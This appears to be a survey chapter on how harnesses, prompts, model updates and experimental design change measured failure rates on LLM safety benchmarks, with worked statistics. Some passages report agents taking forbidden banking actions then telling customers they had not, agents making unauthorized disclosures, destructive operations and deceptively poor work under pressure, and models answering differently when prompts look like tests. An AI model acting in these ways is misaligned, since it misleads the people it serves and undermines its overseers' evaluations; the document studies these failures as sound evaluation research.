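The harness comparisons so far measured how well agents did their work, while safety tests measure failures such as stereotyped answers, flattery or broken rules. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models from early 2026 on four safety tests, both directly and in three harnesses. The nearly full factorial design produced 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, but added the test of sycophancy (siding with the user's opinion) to the plan later. That test has no usable data for Gemini 3 Pro.

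A direct run is a single call to the model. The ReAct harness adds a loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first may then revise it once. In the map-reduce harness, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") each answer one, and a final call combines their answers.

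The effect is largest on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy is 83.5% with direct calls, 84.4% with ReAct, 87.6% with the multi-agent harness and 64.2% with map-reduce. The failure rates and multipliers relative to direct calls in the table are computed from the results.

| | Direct | Map-reduce | Multiplier, map-reduce | Multiplier, multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
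| TruthfulQA | 16.5% | 35.8% | 2.2 | 0.75 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 9.2% | about 17.5% | about 1.9 | about 1.8 |
| Sycophancy | 66.2% | 65.8% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | 25.5% | 17.1% | 0.67 | about 1.0 |
| All four | 24.1% | 31.4% | 1.3 | 1.04 |

(The map-reduce figure for BBQ comes from a reported one extra failure per 12 questions.)

A Wald test for interaction between harness and benchmark gives χ² = 938 with 9 degrees of freedom. A value of around 9 would be typical if each harness multiplied the odds of failure by the same factor on every benchmark. The interaction is a crossover: map-reduce raises failures on two benchmarks and lowers them on a third. The multi-agent harness's overall multiplier of 1.04 is close to 1 only because an improvement on TruthfulQA offsets a large deterioration on BBQ.

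Even the refusal test, with its multiplier of 0.67, gave mixed results. Three quarters of the test's prompts are harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and map-reduce cut these unnecessary refusals by 13.7 points. But Llama 4 refused 94.4% of the harmful requests when called directly and only 83.2% with map-reduce, so its failure rate on those requests tripled (computed).

### Answer options that never reach the workers

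TruthfulQA, BBQ and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice. In the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras traced, half of the original prompts contained answer-option markers, but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts did (computed). The final call still received the whole question. Switching to map-reduce therefore changes both the control loop and the format of the workers' questions, and the multiplier of 2.2 combines the effects of both changes.

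To see how much format matters by itself, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The failure rates and multipliers are computed from the published accuracies:

| | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Multiplier for open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 5.7% | 0.8% | 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA | 20.7% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Sycophancy | 66.3% | 46.7% | 0.70 |
| MMLU | 14.6% | 23.8% | 1.6 |

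Open-ended questions produce fewer failures than multiple-choice questions on the safety tests but more on MMLU. A program scores the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judges the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could therefore account for some of the improvement on the safety tests, though it would have to be lenient only on the safety questions.

These results make the harm from map-reduce harder to explain. If giving workers open-ended questions were the only problem, failures on BBQ and TruthfulQA should have gone down. Gringras does not establish the mechanism, but perhaps the workers answer their sub-questions reasonably and those answers don't indicate which option the final call should choose.

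### What remains with the options restored

Gringras also tested a version of map-reduce that includes the answer options in every worker prompt, using 100 questions from BBQ and 100 from TruthfulQA. The table shows failures out of 200 and computed multipliers relative to direct calls.

| | Direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | Multiplier, map-reduce | Multiplier, options restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
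| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 43 | 14 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38 | 99 | 59 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24 | 54 | 42 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 31 | 66 | 44 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 | 42 | 57 | 57 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| All five | 146 | 319 | 216 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Restoring the options removes about 60% of the extra failures and narrows the range of the models' multipliers from 1.4–3.9 to 1.3–1.8. Much of the apparent interaction between model and harness on these questions may therefore come from the missing options. But the individual multipliers are rough because the counts are small, and the restored version also told workers to consider the options, which may itself have reduced failures.

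A test with LangChain, a commercial framework, supports the same conclusion. In LangChain's version of map-reduce, where workers also see the original question, DeepSeek lost 4 points on 50 BBQ questions, compared with 28 points on the same questions in Gringras's version.

Extra calls seem to do little harm if every call sees the full question. In the format study, Gringras compared direct calls with a harness in which three workers each answered the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers. Each setup produced 328 failures in 1,100 multiple-choice answers. On open-ended questions, direct calls produced 257 failures and the harness produced 263. This harness never splits the question, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of splitting when the format stays the same.

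Unreadable answers add to the problem, as they did in the multiple-choice experiments. With map-reduce, the program couldn't read 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers, compared with 0.3% for direct calls. Leaving out the unreadable answers lowers Opus's multiplier on the three multiple-choice tests from 1.9 to 1.7 (computed).

### Instructions to the critic

The multi-agent harness passes on the whole BBQ question, so lost answer options can't explain why it does badly. Each question gives a passage about two people and asks something about them, such as which one committed a crime. In half of the questions the passage gives the answer, and in the other half the right response is that it can't be determined. With the multi-agent harness, failures more than double when the passage gives the answer, from 15.1% to 32.1%, and fall by more than half when it doesn't, from 3.2% to 1.4%.

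The critic's instructions probably cause this. In a further experiment, Gringras used chains of four calls that differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for bias. The mildest chain changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. The most aggressive chain raised failures for all six models, by a factor of 1.5 for Llama 4 up to 2.9 for Mistral (computed), mostly because models said "unknown" when the passage contained the answer. On TruthfulQA, aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions reduced failures for all six models, although Opus had almost none to begin with.

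The direction of these effects is therefore shared across models, but it depends on the test and on what the critic looks for.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

The harness's effect on failure rates depends on the model (χ² = 493 with 15 degrees of freedom for the interaction). On sycophancy, map-reduce raises Opus's failure rate from 51.0% to 67.8%, a multiplier of 1.33, but lowers Llama 4's from 89.0% to 70.2%, a multiplier of 0.79 (computed). The average multiplier over five models is 0.99, which obscures these opposite effects.

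Much of this crossover comes from differences in the models' failure rates with direct calls, which range from 51% to 89%. With map-reduce, four of the five models have failure rates between 66% and 71%. Among these four, the map-reduce failure rate would generalize from one model to another much better than the multiplier does.

Gringras suspects that the sub-questions pass on the user's opinions. Sycophantic answers were more common when a sub-question mentioned the user's politics, values or stated views (74.6%) than when none did (60.3%). Opus's sub-questions mentioned them in half of its runs, and Llama 4's in a quarter. The models wrote the sub-questions themselves, so the mentions may not have caused the difference, which could instead reflect which questions were harder.

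### Four models under banking rules

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested agents that take actions rather than choose among answer options. The agents served customers of a simulated bank whose 40-section manual was loosely based on EU law. An agent failed if it did something forbidden, such as refunding a fee above the limit, or left out something required. Four open models each handled 156 cases in five harnesses, and a program scored their actions.

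One harness was a plain tool loop with the manual in the prompt. One variant made the model search for the relevant rules, and another had a second copy of the model review each action and message. The remaining harnesses ran the necessary lookups in advance or added a long customer history.

Averaged over models, the share of cases handled correctly ranges from 87.3% with search to 92.1% with the reviewer. Individual models differ more. Qwen3.8 Flash Next handles 93.6% correctly with the reviewer and 82.1% with search, or 2.8 times as many failures (computed). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stays between 87.8% and 89.7% in all five harnesses. The table gives failures out of 156, with multipliers relative to the tool loop (all computed):

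| | Tool loop | Search | Reviewer | Multiplier, search | Multiplier, reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24 | 16 | 11 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18 | 19 | 16 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 16 | 28 | 10 | 1.75 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12 | 16 | 12 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Search appears to lower one model's failure rate and raise another's, but the evidence that harnesses affect the models differently is weak (p = 0.07 for the interaction between model and harness). If each harness changed the odds of failure by the same factor for all four models, differences at least this large would still appear in about 7% of such experiments. Huyut fairly calls the evidence suggestive, but the paper's subtitle presents the uneven effect as a finding.

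The harness effect is significant for Qwen (p < 0.001) and not for DeepSeek V4.1 (p = 0.92), but this doesn't show that the two effects differ, because one p-value can be small and the other large even when the difference between the effects is within chance. The p-value of 0.07 doesn't justify using the same multiplier for every model either, because the experiment is too small to rule out large differences. Huyut's advice to validate each pairing of model and harness is therefore a sensible precaution, though the experiment doesn't prove it necessary.

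The reviewer's effect also depends on the rule. On claims about unauthorized payments, it cuts the failure rate from 31.2% to 12.5%, a multiplier of 0.4 (computed). On the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, the rate stays at 33.3%. The reviewer is the same model as the agent, so it probably makes the same mistakes when counting days. A bank with many loan withdrawals would see a smaller drop in failures than the average.

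In 26% of the episodes with a violation, the agent took the forbidden action and then told the customer it had not. An evaluator who read only the conversation would have counted these episodes as correct refusals. The share was 41% in the harness that runs lookups in advance, where the model writes its actions and its message in one reply and sometimes corrects a date only after listing the action. Scoring only the conversations would therefore understate violations more in that harness than in the others.

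### Conditions that six models rank alike

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for effects that models share. The researchers kept the agent software fixed and varied what the agent's supervisor told it, what other agents told it, and what its long-term memory contained. Each could be protective, neutral or adverse. For example, an adverse supervisor presses the agent to act before it has approval. Six models did 210 office tasks under 16 of the 27 possible combinations.

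Changing any one of the three factors from protective to adverse raised the rates of unauthorized disclosure, destructive operations and deceptively poor work. The average increases ranged from 21 to 48 points, and the rates rose in all six models.

The 16 combinations also ranked in a similar order across models. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.87 for disclosure, 0.70 for destructive operations and 0.72 for poor work. Four of the combinations contain nothing adverse. If two rankings agreed only in placing these four as the safest, with the other twelve in random order, the expected correlation would be 0.56 (computed). The correlation for disclosure is well above that, but the correlations for the other two outcomes may reflect little more than the models being safer when nothing adverse is present.

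Even when two conditions rank models similarly, moving from one to the other can multiply the models' error rates by different factors. An adverse supervisor raises the share of episodes with any unsafe behavior from 30.0% to 74.8% for GPT-5.2 (a computed multiplier of 2.5) and from 12.9% to 21.4% for Tencent's HY-3 (1.7, also computed).

The models share some interactions. The disclosure rate is 16.5% with no adverse conditions, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three. Every pair of adverse conditions produced worse results than all three together on every outcome, and five of the six models followed this pattern. Multiplying the rate by a fixed factor above 1 for each adverse condition cannot reproduce this pattern, because each added condition would then raise the rate. Luo and colleagues suggest that further pressure adds little once the context is full of it, but this would explain a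 plateau better than a fall.

Adding a supportive supervisor and protective peers to an adverse memory raised unsafe behavior by 14.5 points, with an increase in all six models. When peers and memory were neutral, a supportive supervisor cut unsafe behavior by nearly half (computed). Multiplying the separate effects would give the wrong direction, though a correction measured on one of these models might at least have the right sign for the others.

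### Telling the model that it is a test

One condition specific to safety tests is whether the prompt looks like a test. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, presented 20 requests as part of an internal safety evaluation, as messages from a live user, or with no such context. Five small and mid-sized models answered each version repeatedly.

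OLMo-3-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter open model, gave harmful help in 3.6% of its answers under the evaluation wording, about half the 7.1% under the live-user wording. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful help was 17.5 percentage points higher under the evaluation wording. In all four comparisons with OLMo, the effect of wording on refusals differed significantly between models (p ≤ 0.025).

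This is a pilot, and its multiplier for OLMo is fragile because one of the 20 requests produced 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful answers. The differences between models also depend on which judge scores the answers. When Burnat and Davidson replaced the first judge, a general-purpose model, with a classifier that looks for unsafe content, only the interaction for Llama 3.1 8B remained significant (p = 0.036). OLMo's tendency to give less harmful help under the evaluation wording persisted with the classifier.

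With the original judge, the version of OLMo from before instruction training refused 10.7 points less often under the evaluation wording than under the live-user wording. The trained version refused 4.3 points more often under the evaluation wording, though this difference could be due to chance. Training may therefore have reversed the effect of the wording.

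## The same prompt on successive model versions

When a provider replaces a model, the new version can change the baseline failure rate, the effect of a condition, or both. A team that tests only one prompt can't tell which has changed. In an invented example, prompt A fails 10% of the time on the old version and prompt B fails 20%, so switching from A to B multiplies the failure rate by 2. On the new version, prompt A fails 5% of the time. The table shows three possible results for B.

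| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Multiplier for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |
| New version, only the baseline changes | 5% | 10% | 2.0 |
| New version, B doesn't improve | 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| New version, B overtakes A | 5% | 4% | 0.8 |

A team that runs only prompt A sees its failures halve in all three cases, while a team that runs only B sees no change if B doesn't improve. Distinguishing the three cases requires running at least two prompts on at least two versions. The coding experiment used such a design to compare GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but its residuals were too noisy to show much.

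### Two prompts for judging search results

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, ran two prompts on successive versions in six model families. The model grades a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and the researchers compare its grade with a human one. The UMBRELA prompt asks for the grade directly. With EXAM, a model first writes questions for the query, and the grader then rates how well the passage answers each one. The earliest version in each family wrote the questions and later versions reused them, so only the grading changed.

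If any grade other than the human one counts as a failure, the GPT Mini models give these results on the 2019 test set (failure rates and multipliers computed from the published accuracies):

| | UMBRELA | EXAM | Multiplier for EXAM | Same, 2020 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 44.2% | 61.1% | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 54.2% | 62.8% | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 64.4% | 54.9% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
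| GPT-5.4 Mini | 64.9% | 55.5% | 0.86 | 0.83 |

(The paper lists GPT-4.1 Mini first, but OpenAI released it after GPT-4o Mini.)

EXAM does worse than UMBRELA on GPT-4o Mini but better on GPT-5 Mini, a crossover interaction between prompt and version. The move to GPT-5 Mini multiplied failures by 1.46 with UMBRELA and by 0.90 with EXAM (both computed), so someone who tested only one prompt would see only an increase or only a decrease. The reversal appears on both test sets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

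Other model families behave differently. The multiplier for EXAM stays between 0.86 and 0.97 across five versions of Gemini Flash on the 2019 set. For Qwen it ranges from 0.68 to 1.48, and the two extremes come from consecutive versions, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3 (all computed).

The GPT Mini reversal also depends on how failure is measured. By correlation with human grades, UMBRELA beats EXAM on all four GPT Mini versions, and its correlation on the 2019 set falls only from 0.61 with GPT-4o Mini to 0.56 with GPT-5 Mini. Perhaps GPT-5 Mini puts passages in nearly the same order but uses different cutoffs between grades. If so, a search team that needs only the order would notice little change, but one that needs exact grades would have to switch prompts.

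### Correct answers that an update loses

Yu and colleagues also report that GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini got right with UMBRELA, and 11.5% with EXAM. These must be shares of all judgments, because UMBRELA's accuracy fell by 20 to 22 points from between 56% and 60%, which is more than a third of the earlier correct judgments. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini got wrong about half of the earlier correct judgments with UMBRELA and about a quarter with EXAM (computed). EXAM's overall accuracy still rose, because GPT-5 Mini corrected more judgments than it lost.

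Smaller updates can reverse the order of the prompts. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, UMBRELA lost 4.8% and EXAM 11.5%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a rubric steadies the model through a large change but gives a small change more steps at which to alter the grade. They didn't test this directly, though their analysis of Gemini's errors fits the second half of it. In 18% of the judgments lost with EXAM, the newer version reasoned soundly and then gave a grade that contradicted its own reasoning. With UMBRELA this happened in under 1%. (Gemini 3.8 Flash did the sorting, and the researchers checked 50 cases by hand.)

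Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which questions a model would stop answering correctly after an update. They studied six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice, math and coding tests. The new version's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions. On harder math and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same answer often helped, but the best signal changed from one update to the next.

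Even the successful predictions relied on information that a deployed system lacks, namely which questions the old version got right. Among those questions on MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence was lower on an answer it lost than on one it kept 82% to 85% of the time. When the questions the old version got wrong were included, this fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they describe had a clear net gain, which was 1.8 points on HumanEval, or three problems (computed). An analyst therefore can't restrict retesting to the questions that look risky.

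### Test blocks that come and go

Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, gave models a prompt that included tests, asked them to write a priority queue, and counted how many of the tests appeared in the output. The Python tests were doctests, which sit inside a function's documentation, while the Rust tests were in a separate block after the code.

Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 wrote working Rust but dropped every test, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28 tests in each of ten runs. The change seems specific to Rust, because Opus 4.5 kept all the Python tests in 50 runs, whether they were in the documentation, at the end of the file or in a separate file. Jacopin left Opus 4.6 out of the Python experiment to save about $16, expecting it to keep every test too. If so, switching from Python to Rust raised the share of dropped tests by 100 percentage points on Opus 4.5 and did not change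 it on Opus 4.6. These effects can't be expressed as multipliers, because the Python failure rate would be zero for both versions.

Haiku 3 kept all the doctests, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. Jacopin reports no Rust result for Haiku 3.5, so the problem could be specific to doctests or extend to any test in the prompt.

The Rust results for Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 are also single runs. Jacopin describes a second set of runs as an independent replication, but according to a note to the main table, the figures for these three versions come from that set. A single run can be misleading. Mistral Medium kept all 28 Rust tests in each of 50 runs in one batch, but none of 22 in a single run in another. The agreement among the three Opus versions makes an accident less likely, but it covers only one programming task.

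### Prompts written for an older version

Teams usually notice a model update when their existing prompts start to fail. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe this happening at their company, Tursio, which sells software that turns questions into database queries. Tursio's prompts passed 100% of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. After the team rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

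The newer models' lower scores on the old prompts don't show that they were worse at the task, because the developers had adjusted those prompts until GPT-4-32k passed everything. Another model could only match that score or fall below it. The rewritten prompts had likewise been adjusted for GPT-4.1. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how the rewritten prompts scored on GPT-4-32k. If they also scored 100% there, the new prompts would simply be better, but a lower score would mean that each set of prompts suited its own version.

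An instruction that looks unnecessary on one version can also become necessary on the next. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested 60 requirements for tasks such as travel advice, stating each one in some prompts and omitting it from others. In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But across updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. The multiplier for omitting an instruction can therefore be close to 1 when a developer measures it and much higher after the next update.

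The benefit of general prompting techniques also changes between model versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) found that GPT-4 became worse at recognizing prime numbers between March and June 2023, partly because asking it to reason step by step helped less. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) repeated part of Khojah and colleagues' coding experiment on older and newer models. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo and sometimes made GPT-4o perform worse, while Qwen2.5 still gained substantially from worked examples. Results for Mistral were mixed, but the two Mistral models had 7 billion and 123 billion parameters, so size may matter more than version.

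### What version pinning solves

Providers often offer a model under both an alias, such as "gpt-4o", and a dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". The provider can point the alias to a newer version at any time, while the dated name refers to one fixed version. Using the dated name is called *pinning*. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats failure to pin as a software defect, because a program's behavior can then change without any edit to its code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior had reversed.

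Pinning prevents that kind of surprise, but it doesn't make a model's answers repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used two pinned versions of Claude Sonnet to judge other models' answers. When asked again, one version changed 5.16% of its verdicts and the other 14.71%. This variation matters when counting the answers lost in an update. Yu and colleagues found that the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3% of judgments with UMBRELA, and a rerun of the old version might have lost some of those too. Gemini's total accuracy barely changed in their repeat runs, but changes to individual judgments can cancel out in the total.

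A model's behavior may change even when its name does not. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model whose weights and configuration, according to Anthropic, do not change under a given name. During the study, one component of the model's bias halved while another stayed the same, and the model began refusing two questions about veterinary care. The paper suggests that the cause was the software that serves the model, which customers have no setting to keep from changing.

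*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more extreme case with a dated version of GPT-4o. The model's judgments influenced another agent's preferences in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the software that collects the judgments could also explain why the influence was exactly zero in every June run.

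### How long a multiplier stays valid

These studies don't establish a fixed period for which a multiplier stays valid. Google released Gemini Flash 3.5 through 3.8 within three and a half months in 2026, and EXAM's multiplier on the 2019 set stayed below 1 throughout. But an analyst who relied on a multiplier measured on GPT-4o Mini would have chosen the wrong prompt for GPT-5 Mini. Analysts can't know beforehand whether an update will change which prompt is better, so a multiplier is safe to use only for the version it was measured on. Even then, it needs to be remeasured occasionally in case the service has changed.

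Pinning a model version postpones the next full measurement until the provider retires that version. Tripathi and colleagues had a year's notice for GPT-4-32k but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview. During the notice period, a team can still run the old and new prompts on both versions. After the shutdown, a team that hasn't run both prompts on the old version can't find out whether the update changed the baseline or the effect of the prompt.

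## How multipliers and interactions are estimated

The number of runs needed to measure a multiplier, for the first time or after an update, depends mainly on how often the model fails. Because a multiplier is a ratio, statisticians usually calculate its standard error on the logarithmic scale, where chance errors are roughly symmetric. With x₁ failures in n₁ runs under the condition and x₀ failures in n₀ runs at baseline,

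SE(log multiplier) = √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₀)

The 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by e^(1.96 × SE) to the estimate multiplied by that factor. When failures are rare, the 1/n terms are tiny, so precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures.

The *interaction ratio*, which is the observed joint failure rate divided by the rate that multiplication predicts, uses all four cells of a 2×2 table:

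interaction ratio = (rate with both × rate with neither) / (rate with A only × rate with B only)

SE(log interaction ratio) = √(sum of 1/x − 1/n over the four cells)

Every cell adds its own chance error, so the interaction is harder to measure than either multiplier.

### A doubling that 4,000 runs can miss

Suppose an experimenter runs each cell of an invented experiment 1,000 times and counts the failures:

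| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| **No distractors** | 10 (1%) | 30 (3%) |
| **Distractors** | 20 (2%) | 120 (12%) |

Multiplying predicts a joint failure rate of 6%, but the observed rate is 12%, so the interaction ratio is 2. Its standard error on the log scale is 0.43, which gives an interval from 0.86 to 4.7. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no interaction. Even the multiplier for distractors is uncertain, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.3.

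More than half of the variance comes from the baseline cell, which had only ten failures. Moving runs from the joint cell to the baseline helps only a little, because even the best split of the 4,000 runs still leaves the estimate uncertain by a factor of 2.2. An 80% chance of detecting a true doubling would require about 3,100 runs per cell.

Experiments much smaller than this can't show that conditions don't interact. *Mind the instructions* (2023), an early factorial study of prompts, counted each factor's significant interactions with the others and treated factors with many interactions as volatile. Such a count depends on the number of runs as well as the conditions. In the example, the count would be zero, although the true joint rate may well be double the prediction.

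Showing that an interaction is negligible is even harder. An analyst might decide that any interaction ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 is close enough to 1. If the true rates were 1%, 2%, 3% and 6%, the analyst would need more than 15,000 runs per cell to get a confidence interval that fits inside this range.

These calculations assume that all the runs are independent. If every cell uses the same tasks, the true uncertainty may be smaller, because comparing results on the same item cancels shared noise (*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, 2026). But tests often contain near-duplicates, which can make it larger. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) found that the usual methods can overestimate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, the interval in the example would span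 a factor of 7.5 instead of 2.3, before any benefit from pairing (computed). They measured this on sets of attack prompts, which developers often build around known weaknesses, so ordinary tests may contain less duplication.

Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than these formulas imply, especially for agents.

### One failure in 10,000

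If all four failure rates were 100 times lower, the baseline would be 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per cell, the expected number of failures would be 0.1 at baseline and 1.2 in the joint cell. More than half of such experiments would find no failures in any of the first three cells, which would leave the multipliers undefined. Returning to a factor of 2.3 would take about 100,000 runs per cell, or 400,000 in all.

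Adaptive sampling can avoid some of these runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling where estimates are uncertain and stops elsewhere. In nine tests, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned trials while changing the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. A change of that size is small for an accuracy score, but it is more than half of a 1% failure rate. The tests also aimed for intervals 5 points wide, which are too wide to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one. An analyst can set a narrower target, but the tool then needs more runs.

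Optstop has a safeguard that delays stopping when measured performance is below 1%, so as not to miss rare successes. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts scores about 99.99%, so the safeguard would apply only if the analyst scored failures as 1 and successes as 0.

### 729 cells

Six conditions with three settings each give 3⁶ = 729 cells. At 1,000 runs per cell, the full experiment takes 729,000 runs for each model.

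Most of those cells serve to estimate interactions among three or more conditions. The baseline, the main effects and every pairwise interaction take only 1 + 12 + 60 = 73 parameters. If the higher-order interactions are negligible, these parameters can be estimated with a *fractional factorial design*, which runs a chosen subset of the cells. With only two settings per condition, there are 64 cells and 22 parameters, and half of the cells are enough to estimate them.

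With 125 runs in each of those 32 cells, the total is again 4,000. Any two of the six conditions form a 2×2 table with 1,000 runs per combination, so the same 4,000 runs provide fifteen such tables. Each table is about as imprecise as the example above, although failures from the other conditions improve precision somewhat.

Testing each condition at only two settings can hide a threshold or a curve. In the distractor experiments, testing only the shortest and longest contexts would have hidden one for the smallest model.

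### What a fraction mixes up

A smaller example shows the cost of skipping cells. Code three conditions (format, context and tools) as −1 for the baseline setting and +1 for the other, and run only the four of the eight cells where the product of the codes is +1. The failure rates come from the earlier example, with the new format in the place of distractors, and tools have no effect at all:

| Format | Context | Tools | Failure rate |
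|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 2% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 3% |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 12% |

In every row, the code for tools equals the product of the codes for format and context. The effect of tools is therefore *aliased* with the interaction of format and context, so no analysis of these four cells can separate the two. The geometric mean failure rate is √(1 × 12) = 3.5% with tools and √(2 × 3) = 2.4% without. The analyst would give tools a multiplier of 1.4, even though the whole difference comes from an interaction between the other two conditions.

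*Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) describes the same four-cell design as a way to estimate main effects from fewer cells, provided that the pairwise interactions are negligible. Using the design for a table of multipliers would assume that the interactions are negligible, when that is what needs to be tested.

Larger designs give more choice about which effects cannot be separated, or are "aliased". *Statistical testing procedure for the interaction effects of several controllable factors* (2007), which deals with binary outcomes such as pass and fail, considers four conditions, A to D, in eight cells. If the experimenter sets D by the product of A and C, the effect of D is aliased with the interaction between A and C. If D is set by the product of A, B and C, the main effects are not aliased with pairwise interactions, but those interactions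 are aliased with each other. An analyst could then detect an interaction without knowing whether it is between A and B or between C and D.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five optional features in the training of small language models by running 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice each. This design estimates main effects separately from pairwise interactions, but it can't distinguish each pairwise interaction from the interaction of the other three features. The statistical model also has as many coefficients as tested combinations, so it fits the averages perfectly, and the fit can't show whether the model leaves anything out.

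With six two-setting conditions, running the 32 cells whose codes multiply to +1 works slightly better, because each pairwise interaction is aliased only with the four-way interaction of the other conditions. With three settings per condition, the matching design needs 243 of the 729 cells. *TCARD* (2026) applies two-level designs to prompt engineering and constrains how many features a run combines.

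### Messing's error model

The formulas so far cover chance error for a fixed set of prompts and models. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, asks how far an average score would move if an evaluator had chosen other items, prompts or models. The statistical model is a sum:

score = overall mean + item + prompt + temperature + model + item×prompt + item×temperature + prompt×temperature + item×model + prompt×model + cell error + run noise

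The symbol × denotes an interaction between two factors, not their product. The item term is high for easy questions, and the prompt term is high for wordings that help on average. The item×prompt term captures wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. The model term refers to the model under test, or to the judge where a language model grades the answers. Cell error combines the interactions of three or more factors, and run noise is the difference between identical runs. No term covers the interaction between temperature and model.

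This is a *mixed model*, meaning it treats some terms as random and others as fixed. Messing treats items and prompts as random draws from larger populations because evaluators want results that hold for other questions and wordings. Temperature and model are fixed because evaluators choose them on purpose. For agents, a different harness counts as a different prompt.

Each random term has a variance component. In the variance of the average score, the design divides the components by different numbers:

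| Component | Divided by |
|---|---|
| Item; item×temperature | items |
| Prompt; prompt×temperature | prompts |
| Model | models |
| Item×prompt | items × prompts |
| Item×model | items × models |
| Prompt×model | prompts × models |
| Cell error | items × prompts × models |
| Run noise | items × prompts × models × runs per cell |

Adding items reduces every component that involves items, as well as cell error and run noise, but not the components that involve only prompts, models or temperature. Ordinary confidence intervals omit those remaining components, so with more items they narrow around a value specific to one prompt and one judge. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, a nominal 95% interval contained the reference value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons.

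The largest component of variance depends on the test. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark scored by three judge models, differences between judges make up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, items within a hazard category 20.8%, the item×judge interaction 16.7% and the prompt×judge interaction 12.4%. The prompt's main effect is below 0.5%. Changing the wording of the judge's instructions therefore shifts scores in different directions for different judges, and these shifts mostly cancel out in the average over judges.

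On MMLU, which needs no judge, items account for about 80% of the variance and all prompt terms together for 2.7%. The four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, so the worst produced 1.1 times as many failures as the best (computed). But the prompt share depends mostly on which prompts the evaluator accepts as versions of the same test. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of the responses to it were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would raise the prompt share to 70%.

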